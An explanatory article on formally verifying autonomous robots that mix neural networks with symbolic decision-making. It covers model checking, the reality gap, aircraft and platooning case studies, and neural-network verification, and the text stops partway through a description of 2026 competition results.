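# Verifying robots that combine learned and symbolic AI, and the gap between simulation and physical machines

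## Two kinds of AI in one robot, and what it means to verify a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft, inspection machines in nuclear plants and delivery carts in hospitals. Such machines can injure people, so their builders and regulators look for evidence that they will behave as intended. Producing this evidence is called verification. Verifying robots is hard partly because their software often combines neural networks, which interpret the sensor data, with explicit rules or plans, which determine the actions. A technique that works on the rules usually does not work on the networks. Another difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from mathematical models and simulators, and a physical machine can behave in ways that they do not capture.

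### The layers of a robot

Engineers typically build a robot's software in layers. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes three. The bottom layer controls hardware such as motors, brakes and sensors. The middle layer, called middleware, carries messages between programs and gives them a common interface to the hardware. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is one of the most popular examples. The top layer is the decision-making software.

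One example is a robot cart that carries linen along hospital corridors. Its camera produces images, which are grids of numbers, but its planner, the part that makes decisions, works with named facts such as "path clear" or "at the lift". A neural network computes a score for "person or object ahead" from each image, and a line of code compares the score with a threshold to set "path clear" to true or false. The planner uses that fact to choose whether to drive, wait or take another route, and the control software turns the choice into wheel speeds. The cart then moves, the camera has a new view, and the cycle repeats.

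Sensing leads to action, and action changes what the robot senses next. This cycle is called the closed loop, and it matters for verification because errors feed back. A wrong fact can cause a wrong movement, which may leave the camera facing a scene that the network handles worse than the last.

Not every robot has a separate decision-maker. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) noted that purely sub-symbolic designs were still common in some areas, including robotics. Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, discussed the question again in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said engineers in aerospace and the car industry had given him the impression that layered designs with an explicit decision module were spreading. He called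 this evidence anecdotal and was unsure whether robotics was moving the same way.

### Symbolic and sub-symbolic components

The cart's planner is a symbolic component, which means it makes decisions using explicit rules, logic or plans about named facts. One rule might be "if the goal is ward 6 and the path is clear, drive forward". The network is a sub-symbolic component, which means numerical parameters learned from data determine its behaviour.

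According to Luckcuck's *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2021), symbolic software is relatively easy to inspect, but somebody has to write down the knowledge it needs, and some problems, such as recognising a person in a camera image, are hard to state as rules. Sub-symbolic software suits these problems, where people have plenty of examples of the answer but cannot describe well how to reach it. For safety-critical robots, Luckcuck recommends using symbolic software for high-level decisions and planning, confining learned components to the functions that need them, and designing the architecture so that their failures do not spread.

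The planner's rules are easier to inspect than a network because each rule has a readable meaning and the planner has far fewer possible inputs. A reader can look at the rule about ward 6, see which condition triggered it and ask whether that condition is right, but can't read a single network parameter this way. A planner that reads ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Even for a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

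Rules lose some of this advantage as their number grows. When an interviewer for MIRI asked Fisher to compare 100,000 rules with 100,000 nodes of a statistical network, he replied that rules stay fairly transparent in large numbers but that the tools for proving things about them do not scale so well. His group therefore tries to keep the symbolic part small. He hoped that in future systems a good logical language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000 or even 100, but he gave no measurements to support this.

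### Properties, models and proofs

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification, in the definition Luckcuck takes from the profession's standard reference guide, is the attempt to ensure that a product meets its specification. Validation is the attempt to ensure that the product serves its intended purpose. If the cart's specification requires it to stop at least half a metre from any obstacle, checking that it does so is verification. Validation includes finding out whether half a metre is enough on a ward where patients walk on crutches, which no proof about the cart can establish.

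A property is a precise statement about behaviour that someone wants to verify. Robots act over time, so researchers often write properties in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators about time. Two of them are enough here. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, define □ as "at all future moments" and ◇ as "in some future moment"; the usual names are "always" and "eventually". For the cart:

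- □ ¬collision: always, no collision (a safety property).
- ◇ delivered: eventually, the linen arrives (a liveness property).

A cart that never leaves its charging station satisfies the safety property, so a useful specification needs both safety and liveness properties. One recorded collision disproves the safety property, but no finite recording can disprove the liveness property, because the linen might still arrive later.

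Formal verification assesses whether a model, meaning a mathematical description of the robot and its surroundings, satisfies a property written in formal logic. The most common method is model checking, an automatic and exhaustive search of the model's states for a violation. Suppose a model of the cart records which of ten stretches of corridor the cart occupies, whether the path is clear and whether the cart is moving, which gives 40 states. The checker starts at the initial state and follows every transition in the model until it finds a collision or runs out of new states. If it finds a collision, it returns the steps that led there as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states first, the safety property is true of the model. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states the checker may have to search, so thirty more facts would raise the number from 40 to about 43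 billion.

A simulation, by contrast, computes step by step what happens in one chosen case. It can include far more physical detail than a model small enough for exhaustive search. But simulations and physical tests examine only part of what a program can do, as Luckcuck and colleagues point out, so they cannot support reliable conclusions about the whole program.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster assign a technique to each level of the robot: formal verification for the high-level decisions, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the control software, and tests in real environments for the hardware. The difficulty is combining the results. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, note that engineers build each layer on the assumption that the layers below it behave correctly, so a proof about the planner depends on that assumption too.

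### When a proof about a model holds for the robot

The research project UnCoVerCPS's *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* warns that all formal proofs are relative to the model that the verifier used. A property proved for every behaviour of the model also holds for the real robot if every behaviour of the robot is also a behaviour of the model. In set notation, this condition is B(robot) ⊆ B(model), where B(robot) and B(model) are the sets of behaviours of the robot and the model.

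The model must include every behaviour of the real cart, but it can also include behaviours the cart never shows. Suppose the model allows any stopping distance between 0.5 and 1.2 metres, and the real cart always stops within 0.6 to 0.9 metres. The proof still applies to the real cart, although the model is imprecise. If the cart once needs 1.3 metres on a wet floor, the proof does not cover that run, whether or not a collision follows. If the model allows too wide a range, the checker may report collisions at stopping distances the real cart never needs, and the designer will then slow the cart or widen its clearances unnecessarily.

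Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that ordinary engineering models do not meet the condition. Engineers fit these models to minimise the average prediction error, so they describe a system well on average but do not bound how far the real system may stray from the prediction. A model that predicts a stopping distance of 0.75 metres can be right on average while half of all stops run longer.

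What counts as a behaviour needs a definition as well, and the choice determines which properties carry over. Lützow and colleagues distinguish three relations of increasing strictness, under the general name of conformance:

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | at each time step, every output the robot can produce | safety properties of the form "this output never occurs" |
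| Trace conformance | every whole sequence of outputs | temporal-logic properties of the outputs |
| Simulation conformance | every sequence of outputs together with internal states | properties of the internal states as well |

("Simulation" in the last relation is a term from logic, unrelated to simulators.) Their running example, a pendulum, shows why the distinction matters. In the model, a single disturbance moves the first angle reading to either a or −a, and the second reading repeats the first. The model can therefore produce only the sequences (a, a) and (−a, −a). A real pendulum that read a and then −a would still satisfy reachset conformance, because the model can reach both values at each step. The property "the reading never changes sign" would then hold for the model but not for the pendulum.

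Engineers can test conformance on a physical machine but cannot prove it. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, but engineers can take only a finite number of measurements on a real machine, and the check holds only for those samples. So even the most rigorous proof about a robot relies on conformance, which can only be tested by experiment.

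In a robot like the cart, this premise can fail in two places. The first is the handover of facts to the planner. As Luckcuck and colleagues describe, many models of decision-making assume that some component supplies facts that represent the sensor data. Dennis and colleagues make this explicit by verifying □ B ¬bad instead of □ ¬bad, where B means "the decision-maker believes", that is, holds as a stored fact. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a search robot that may leave an area only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. This property can be proved, and it still holds if the sensors miss someone under the rubble and the robot leaves. The researchers accept this because their guarantees concern the system's decisions, not its effects. Conclusions about survivors or collisions also require the premise that the stored facts are true, which is a premise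 about the network if the robot uses a learned network to see.

The other place is the machine itself. Sensor accuracy and motor performance vary, and parts wear or break. Even if the network correctly detects a bed blocking the corridor and the planner issues a stop command, the cart may still slide into the bed.

### Two meanings of "reality gap"

Researchers call this kind of mismatch the reality gap, a phrase with two related uses. One is from the evolutionary robotics of the 1990s, where researchers used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers, varying and selecting them over many generations. They used simulators because testing each candidate on hardware took too long. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

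In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex tested the warning on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, and used it to evolve neural-network controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. They ran the simulator with no noise, with the level of random noise measured on the robot, and with double that level, doing five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level. Then they copied the controllers to the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 without noise, 8.0 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise. For light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4.

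Controllers failed on the real robot when they had evolved with too little noise or too much. One evolved without noise kept turning through exactly ninety degrees in simulation, so it circled the arena forever. The real robot never turned through exactly ninety degrees, so it could not settle into the circuit, and it ran into things because its network was blind on one side. Another controller, evolved to seek light, relied on extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold. On the real robot it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The marks are subjective, and each average covers only five controllers. Jakobi and colleagues also acknowledged that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than many other robots, and they expected their approach to become less feasible as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complex ways. Still, their best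 controllers behaved almost identically in simulation and on the real robot, a closer match than Brooks had allowed for.

In formal methods, Luckcuck defines the reality gap as the difference between the real world and the models that verifiers write at design time. The gap can come from a wrong noise figure or from leaving out a whole kind of event. For example, some verification work assumes that the surroundings are fixed and known before the robot arrives, which is false if a nurse pushes a bed out of a side room. Adding probabilities to a model helps only with events that the model includes.

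The two uses need different standards. A simulator can be more or less faithful, and a controller that scores eight out of ten may be good enough. The condition for transferring a proof is either met or not, because the proof does not cover any real behaviour outside the model. Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that models of the real world can never be perfect, and take this as a reason to verify decisions instead of outcomes. But an imperfect model can still meet the condition if it includes every real behaviour, which weakens their argument. Farrell and colleagues raise the more serious obstacle that models that narrow the gap often become too large to verify.

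Crude models can still find faults. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study by Sotiropoulos and others in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field tests. They suggest that simple formal models might do as well. The figure deserves some caution, because reproducing a known bug is easier than discovering one, and the study covered one robot and could not count the bugs that the field tests had missed.

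### How much verification work touches learned components

Most research applying formal methods to robots does not cover their sub-symbolic components. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers on robots that can move through their surroundings, selected from 20,764 search results covering 2007 to 2024. Of these papers, 31 (17%) applied formal methods to at least one sub-symbolic component. The yearly number of such papers has risen since 2018, but the highest was six, in 2024.

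Model checking was the most common technique in the collection, used in 130 papers, compared with 24 for runtime verification (checking properties while the robot operates) and 18 for theorem proving. This ranking partly reflects the search terms, which named those three techniques. Azaiez and colleagues also didn't search two large databases, Scopus and Springer Link, directly. They could find papers there only through a Google Scholar export limited to 999 results, so there are probably more than 31 papers on learned components.

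The 31 papers aren't all about vision, either. They use a similar mix of techniques to the other 150. The one clear exception is formal control synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a formal specification, which is much more common where a robot has learned components. The survey team connects this with the growing use of learning in navigation and control.

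## Proofs about symbolic decision-making

Much of the work on proving properties of a robot's decision-maker concerns rational agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and keep the reasons for each choice in a readable form. Many follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, whose terms are metaphors. Beliefs are entries in a list that describe the program and its surroundings, and they can be false. Desires are the program's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

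### How a checker explores an agent program

GWENDOLEN is a BDI programming language designed for verification. A GWENDOLEN program has initial beliefs, initial goals and plans of the form "event : guard ← deeds". When the event occurs and the guard is true, the program carries out the deeds.

Consider a warehouse robot that carries crates to a packing station. In each cycle it reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and picks one of three plans, shown here in simplified notation:

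```
next_step : {B obstacle}                        <- wait
next_step : {not B obstacle, not B at_station}  <- advance
next_step : {not B obstacle, B at_station}      <- unload
```

As before, B marks a stored belief. The deed "advance" commands the wheels to move the robot a short distance forward.

The model checker for such programs is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It builds on Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program, records each point where the run could continue in more than one way, and goes back to try the alternatives. In the method Dennis and colleagues describe, the verifier first reads the agent program to find every perception, meaning every fact that sensors or other programs can report to it. AJPF then runs the agent with all possible combinations of these perceptions and tests the property in each state. If the verifier knows something about the agent's surroundings,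 such as that two perceptions never occur together, they can add it as an explicit assumption.

The warehouse robot has two perceptions, "obstacle" and "at_station", so each cycle has four possible inputs. One property to check is:

□ (B obstacle → ¬advance)

This means "always, if the robot believes there is an obstacle, it does not advance". Two of the four inputs include an obstacle, and for both, only the plan that waits has a true guard, so the property holds. If a programmer had left "not B obstacle" out of the second plan and listed that plan first, the search would have found a run in which the robot advances and returned it as a counterexample.

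Ordinary model checking works on a model of the software, which may differ from the software itself. AJPF runs the agent's actual code, so nobody has to show that a model of the agent matches it. The agent's environment still needs a model, and the search is much slower than in ordinary model checking.

### The pilotless aircraft studies

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried this on the Executive, a software agent that makes the decisions for a pilotless aircraft. The agent had 44 plans. They chose three of the UK's Rules of the Air, which human pilots follow: an aircraft must turn right when another approaches head-on, make its turns to the left near an airfield unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. Simple stand-ins for the sensors and the navigation system sent alerts to the Executive at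 arbitrary moments, and the team did not model the sky or the aircraft's flight.

The head-on rule became □ (B object_approaching → B direction_right). This means that whenever the Executive has stored the belief "an object is approaching", it has also stored the belief "my direction is right". The check does not cover the flight controls, which determine whether the aircraft really turns.

To test the method, the team planted a fault by removing the priority that the correct program gives to collision avoidance over navigation. Near an airfield, the aircraft would then start turning right to avoid the object, but turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when the team checked the head-on rule. AJPF took minutes or hours to check each rule, while SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, took milliseconds on a simpler version of the agent written in SPIN's own modelling language.

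The team then changed the Executive so that it turns left if the other aircraft seems about to turn left, because turning right would make a collision more likely. A sensible pilot would probably do the same, but it breaks the written rule, so the team rewrote the property to allow it, and the agent passed. This shows only that the program satisfies the formula, and someone still has to judge whether the formula is right.

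That judgement became harder in a larger study. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked a more developed Executive against 23 properties. Fifteen came from interviews with experts about good flying practice, and the rest from the Rules of the Air. Three rules (turn right when head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and never fly dangerously close to another aircraft) became the same formula: if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in its "emergency avoid" phase. A separate route planner handles the right turn itself. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so an Executive that reacted a minute late would satisfy the formula.

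Webster and colleagues state the assumptions that connect the formula to the rules: the sensors are always accurate, every intruder is detected and reported, the route planner always finds a way round other aircraft, and the flight controls carry out the plan. These assumptions rule out most of the possible causes of a mid-air collision.

The study's strongest result was finding a fault that nobody had planted. The Executive received a new fuel reading at three points in a mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. AJPF found the fault in under six minutes, after searching 28 states. The team's simulated flights had missed it because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After the repair, AJPF searched 365 states in just under two hours and found no error.

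The rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from any other could not be checked in a model made only of alerts, because such a model contains no distances. The team built a simple model of two aircraft approaching each other head-on at constant height, and AJPF confirmed the rule for 1,001 sensor ranges between about 16,700 and 20,000 feet. They also compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator. The model's aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulator's turned gradually. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's distance to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's, and the rule held for every sensor range.

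The condition for transferring a proof was therefore not met even between a model and a simulator, because the model did not include the simulator's wider turns. The model also erred in the dangerous direction, showing more clearance than the simulator. The 820 feet is still well above 500 feet, but the comparison covers only one manoeuvre at one sensor range, and no real aircraft flew it.

### Adding time: the vehicle platoon

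Many safety requirements involve deadlines, which AJPF cannot check. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* when verifying platoons, groups of vehicles that follow a lead vehicle with a human driver. A vehicle that wants to join asks the leader for permission. If it will enter in the middle, the leader first tells the vehicle behind the gap to drop back. The driver of the joining vehicle then changes lane manually, and automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering.

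The team verified the agent program and the timing separately. They used AJPF on the agent program of a single vehicle, with simple models of the vehicle's responses and of messages from other vehicles. The properties included "if a vehicle never believes it has the leader's agreement, it never starts to change lane" and "if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead, it never switches on automatic steering". This took around 12 hours. They checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for state diagrams with clocks, on a hand-made model of a leader and three followers. In less than three seconds, Uppaal confirmed properties such as "a vehicle receives permission to join only after the gap has opened" and "joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds".

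Kamali and colleagues prove that the two sets of results can be combined, but only because none of their requirements sets a deadline for a belief. Their method covers requirements such as "the vehicle finishes within five seconds" and "the vehicle believes it has started", but not "within five seconds, the vehicle believes it has started".

The models allow for vehicles failing to change lane in time, but they assume that vehicles always adjust their spacing on time and that the leader handles one request at a time. They also omit the safety procedures for slow or lost radio messages, which is a more serious gap. A platoon needs these procedures to stay together through a short delay and to break up after a long one. When the team added them to the agent, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property, so the team left them out. This is the scaling problem that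 Fisher described to MIRI.

A follow-up paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), adds reasoning about road space. Each vehicle has a reservation, the space it needs to operate safely. It can also claim space in another lane and turns the claim into a reservation once it decides the lane change is safe.

### From belief to world

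All these agent properties start from what the program believes. The warehouse robot shows what is missing between such a property and safety. AJPF can prove the first line below, but people in the warehouse need the second:

- Proved: □ (B obstacle → ¬advance). Always, if the robot believes there is an obstacle, it does not advance.
- Needed: □ (obstacle → ¬advance). Always, if there is an obstacle, it does not advance.

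The second follows from the first with one more premise:

- Missing: □ (obstacle → B obstacle). Always, if there is an obstacle, the robot believes there is.

The proof shows that the robot stops when it believes there is an obstacle. To conclude that it stops for a real obstacle, we must also assume that the obstacle produces this belief. Suppose a crate in black plastic wrap lies in the aisle. The robot's neural network gives it a score of 0.4, below the 0.5 threshold for an obstacle, so "obstacle" is not added to the robot's beliefs and the robot hits the crate. The proved property still holds during the collision, because it restricts the robot only when the belief is present.

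Work on the planner cannot supply the missing premise, because it concerns the camera, the network and the crate. In the aircraft study's 500-foot check, for example, the Executive believes "separation unsafe" exactly when the distance in the model is below 500 feet, because the programmers built that premise into the model. A real aircraft would need a sensor that makes it true.

The premise also requires the belief to be held at every moment when an obstacle is present, so a network that takes 0.3 seconds to process an image makes the premise false for 0.3 seconds each time an obstacle appears. A realistic version would set a deadline for forming the belief, but the platoon method excludes requirements of that kind. No real network meets the premise every time, so engineers have to work with measured error rates, and combining these with a proof requires other methods.

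Believing in an obstacle that isn't there does less harm than missing a real one. The robot remains safe, but if it makes this mistake often, it may never deliver its crates, so the premise □ (B obstacle → obstacle) matters for liveness.

### Hybrid proofs and the stopping distance

Even a robot that sees the crate can hit it, because "does not advance" describes a command, and a moving robot needs distance to stop. Hybrid proofs account for this by covering both discrete decisions and continuous motion. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to produce such proofs for a broad class of robot controllers. Because a theorem prover constructs a mathematical proof instead of searching states one by one, its result can cover infinitely many speeds and positions, and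 symbols such as b can stand for any braking strength.

A simplified case shows how such a proof works. A robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least b, and up to t seconds pass before its next decision takes effect. At deceleration b the robot needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). Before braking begins it may travel another v·t. It can safely keep its speed for one more cycle if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies:

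d > v²/(2b) + v·t

KeYmaera works with hybrid programs, a notation in which the whole robot fits on one line:

( (brake ∪ (?d > v²/(2b) + v·t ; keep speed)) ; move for at most t seconds )*

The sign ∪ means the robot may do either of two things, "?" means it may continue only if the condition is true, and "*" means the whole cycle repeats any number of times. "Move" stands for differential equations that describe how distance and speed change.

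To prove that the robot never hits the obstacle, it is enough to show that d > v²/(2b), meaning the robot has more room than it needs to brake, is true at the start and stays true. If the robot brakes at b, every centimetre it travels takes one centimetre off both d and the remaining braking distance, so the inequality stays true. Braking harder shortens the remaining braking distance even faster. The robot keeps its speed only if d is greater than v²/(2b) + v·t when the cycle begins. It then travels at most v·t during the cycle, which leaves d greater than v²/(2b). The inequality therefore holds through every cycle, and d never reaches zero.

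For a speed of 2 metres per second, braking of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, the condition requires more than 1.5 metres. Each assumption behind this figure can fail:

- **The brakes.** On a wet floor, or with a heavy load, braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared. The robot would then need 2.5 metres. If it reacted at 1.6 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second.
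- **The reaction time.** The time t has to include everything from the light entering the camera to the brakes gripping, not just the planner's own computation.
- **Constant speed.** A robot that may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during the reaction time needs about 1.8 metres.
- **A stationary obstacle.** A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 1.25 metres before it stops, so the robot needs 2.75 metres.
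- **The measurements.** The robot must have detected the obstacle, and must not overestimate d or underestimate v.

Mitsch and colleagues go well beyond this case. Their robots steer and accelerate in two dimensions, and their obstacles may move in any way up to a known maximum speed. Moving obstacles make it necessary to define safety with care, since nobody can build a robot that a determined driver cannot hit. The definitions therefore specify which collisions are the robot's fault:

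| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What the proof needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never hits a stationary obstacle | Obstacles do not move |
| Passive safety | It is never moving when a collision happens | Obstacles' maximum speed |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves obstacles enough room to avoid it | Also their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids collisions only in the directions for which it is responsible | Which parts of its surroundings the sensors cover |

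Passive safety alone would allow a robot to dart in front of a forklift and stop, leaving the driver unable to avoid a collision. Passive friendly safety rules this out. Mitsch and colleagues also prove that their safe robots can still reach a goal and cross an intersection.

Hybrid proofs can also allow for imperfect sensors, as long as the error has a limit. If the measured distance d may be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, the robot can subtract 10 centimetres before testing the condition. Position sensors often have such a limit, but a neural network that overlooks a crate reports no distance to subtract from. These proofs therefore also depend on the missing premise about belief, which here is that d exists and is nearly right. Mitsch and colleagues also describe how to turn their proofs into monitors that compare the robot with the model while the robot runs.

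### Remote Agent and the code nobody checked

A proof also covers only the software that the verifiers include. The best-known example comes from NASA's Remote Agent, a program that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 during an experiment in May 1999. One component made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of this Executive with SPIN in 1997. They concentrated on its lock table, which keeps tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needs the camera on, for example, locks that condition so that no other task can switch the camera off. A background program, the daemon, compares the table with the spacecraft's actual state and steps in if a locked condition fails. The daemon sleeps until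 something changes.

SPIN led to the discovery of five errors. One let a task end without releasing a lock, three could prevent tasks from learning that a condition they relied on had failed, and the fifth only wasted time. The developers accepted that tests would not have found them. One error involved the daemon, which checks for changes before going to sleep. If a change arrives after that check but before the daemon is asleep, the wake-up signal comes too early and the daemon goes to sleep without responding to the change. Havelund and colleagues recommended making the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

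Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning, it failed to carry out a command. Two parts of the Executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was again a missing protection against interruption, with the same form as the daemon's error but in a related subsystem that the 1997 study had not modelled. More than 300 hours of system tests on the ground had not triggered the deadlock, because it needed very unlikely timing.

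The engineers found the cause the same day, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. They had written a repair but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock very unlikely to recur. A second team then looked for the fault without any contact with the engineers. They read the code, picked out a suspicious section, modelled it in Java and found the deadlock with Java PathFinder. This shows that the technique could have found the error before the flight, although the second team knew there was a fault to look for.

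The 1997 study covered so little partly because building the model took so much work. Reducing about 3,000 lines of the original program to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks, while each of SPIN's searches took between half a second and 20 seconds. The team made most of the simplifications informally, so the model may also have lost errors that were in the code. This experience led NASA to develop Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is based, to reduce the work of writing models by hand. Once the team knew about the daemon's error, engineers could also have searched the rest of the Executive for other places where a program checks for new events and then sleeps, which would have taken less work and might have been effective.

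### Plans written by a language model

In all these cases, people wrote the decision-making program and then verified it. A newer design uses a language model, a neural network that generates text, to write a plan for each request. A symbolic checker then accepts or rejects the plan before the robot acts. Nobody has to verify the language model, because its output is a short list of named steps that the checker can examine like any other plan.

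Suppose a worker tells the warehouse robot to bring crate 12 to the packing station and to stay out of aisle 3 while people are working there. The language model proposes driving through aisle 3, picking up the crate, driving to the station and unloading. The checker has a list of current facts and a description of what must be true before each action and what changes after it. It works through the plan one step at a time, updating the facts after each step. In the first step the robot enters aisle 3 while "people in aisle 3" is on the list, so the checker rejects the plan. It can return the reason to the language model, which then tries again.

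A check like this can catch steps in the wrong order, actions that are impossible at that point, broken rules and plans that never reach the goal, whatever caused the language model's mistake. But it relies on its list of facts and its action descriptions. If the cameras have missed the people in aisle 3, the checker will accept the dangerous plan. It will also accept a plan to lift a crate that is too heavy if the description of "pick up" does not mention weight.

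If the language model also translates the worker's request into logic, it could turn "stay out of aisle 3" into "do not stop in aisle 3", and the checker would then enforce the wrong rule. People also translate rules imperfectly, as when three air rules became one formula. A person who knows the warehouse should therefore review the formal rules, and fixed safety rules should not depend on a new translation for each request.

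Checking a single plan also gives a narrower guarantee than AJPF does. AJPF examines everything an agent program could do under every combination of perceptions, while the plan check covers only that plan and the facts at the time. If someone walks into aisle 3 a minute later, the robot needs another check before it continues.

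## Proofs about neural networks on their own

The warehouse robot's proof is missing the premise that the robot believes there is an obstacle whenever there is one. Whether that premise holds depends largely on the robot's neural network. Researchers can prove some things about networks too, because a trained network is a mathematical function with fixed parameters. It computes its output by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple non-linear operations.

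A typical proof shows that for every input x in a stated set D, the output f(x) stays in a stated set S:

∀x ∈ D: f(x) ∈ S

For a network that classifies images, D usually contains every image close to one chosen photograph, and S contains every output that gives the photograph's class. The usual name for this property is local robustness. "Close" most often means that no pixel value differs from the photograph's by more than a small amount ε. Colour images usually store three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, so the smallest useful ε lets each value move by one step. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even this ε puts far too many images in D to test one by one, and a proof has to cover the whole set at once.

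### Bounding and case splitting

Many networks consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit computes max(0, z) and goes by the name ReLU. A network with two of these units is small enough to work through by hand:

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1

Suppose the property to prove is "y is at most 1.5".

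One basic method is to carry intervals through the network. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −1 and 1. Each unit's output then lies between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent even though they can never both be positive.

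The other basic method splits the problem into cases according to whether each unit outputs zero. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first unit outputs zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds. The drawback is the amount of computation, because each unit has two cases and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

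Practical tools combine the two methods in branch and bound. The tool first computes bounds for the whole set D. If they are too loose, it splits D into two cases by the sign of one unit and bounds each separately. It repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. Many units have the same sign throughout D and never need splitting. For networks with few inputs, the tool can split the input ranges instead, though this is impractical for an image with 3,072 values. In the example, halving both ranges gives four boxes, and plain intervals prove that y is at most 1 in each.

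Better bounds also reduce the splitting. A tool can keep a formula for how each bound depends on the inputs, instead of only an interval. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2, the straight line joining the ends of its graph. Adding the lines for the two units gives (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving an upper bound of 1, which proves the property without splitting. In larger networks, the lines are inexact at many units, so the tool still has to split.

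*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Intervals alone are sound but incomplete, as the example shows. Case splitting can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilotless aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and used it to check ten properties of a set of 45 networks built for this task. Each network has only 300 units and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. One property is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The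 checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The yearly contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) now uses the same networks as a routine benchmark. The organisers allowed about two minutes for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. A deliberately simple entry, which searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits the problem into smaller cases, proved only 54 of the 139.

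Across the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU). Vibecheck, whose developers had the language model Claude write it over two months, came second with 3,108. The problems vary greatly in size and kind, as a selection of α,β-CROWN's results shows:

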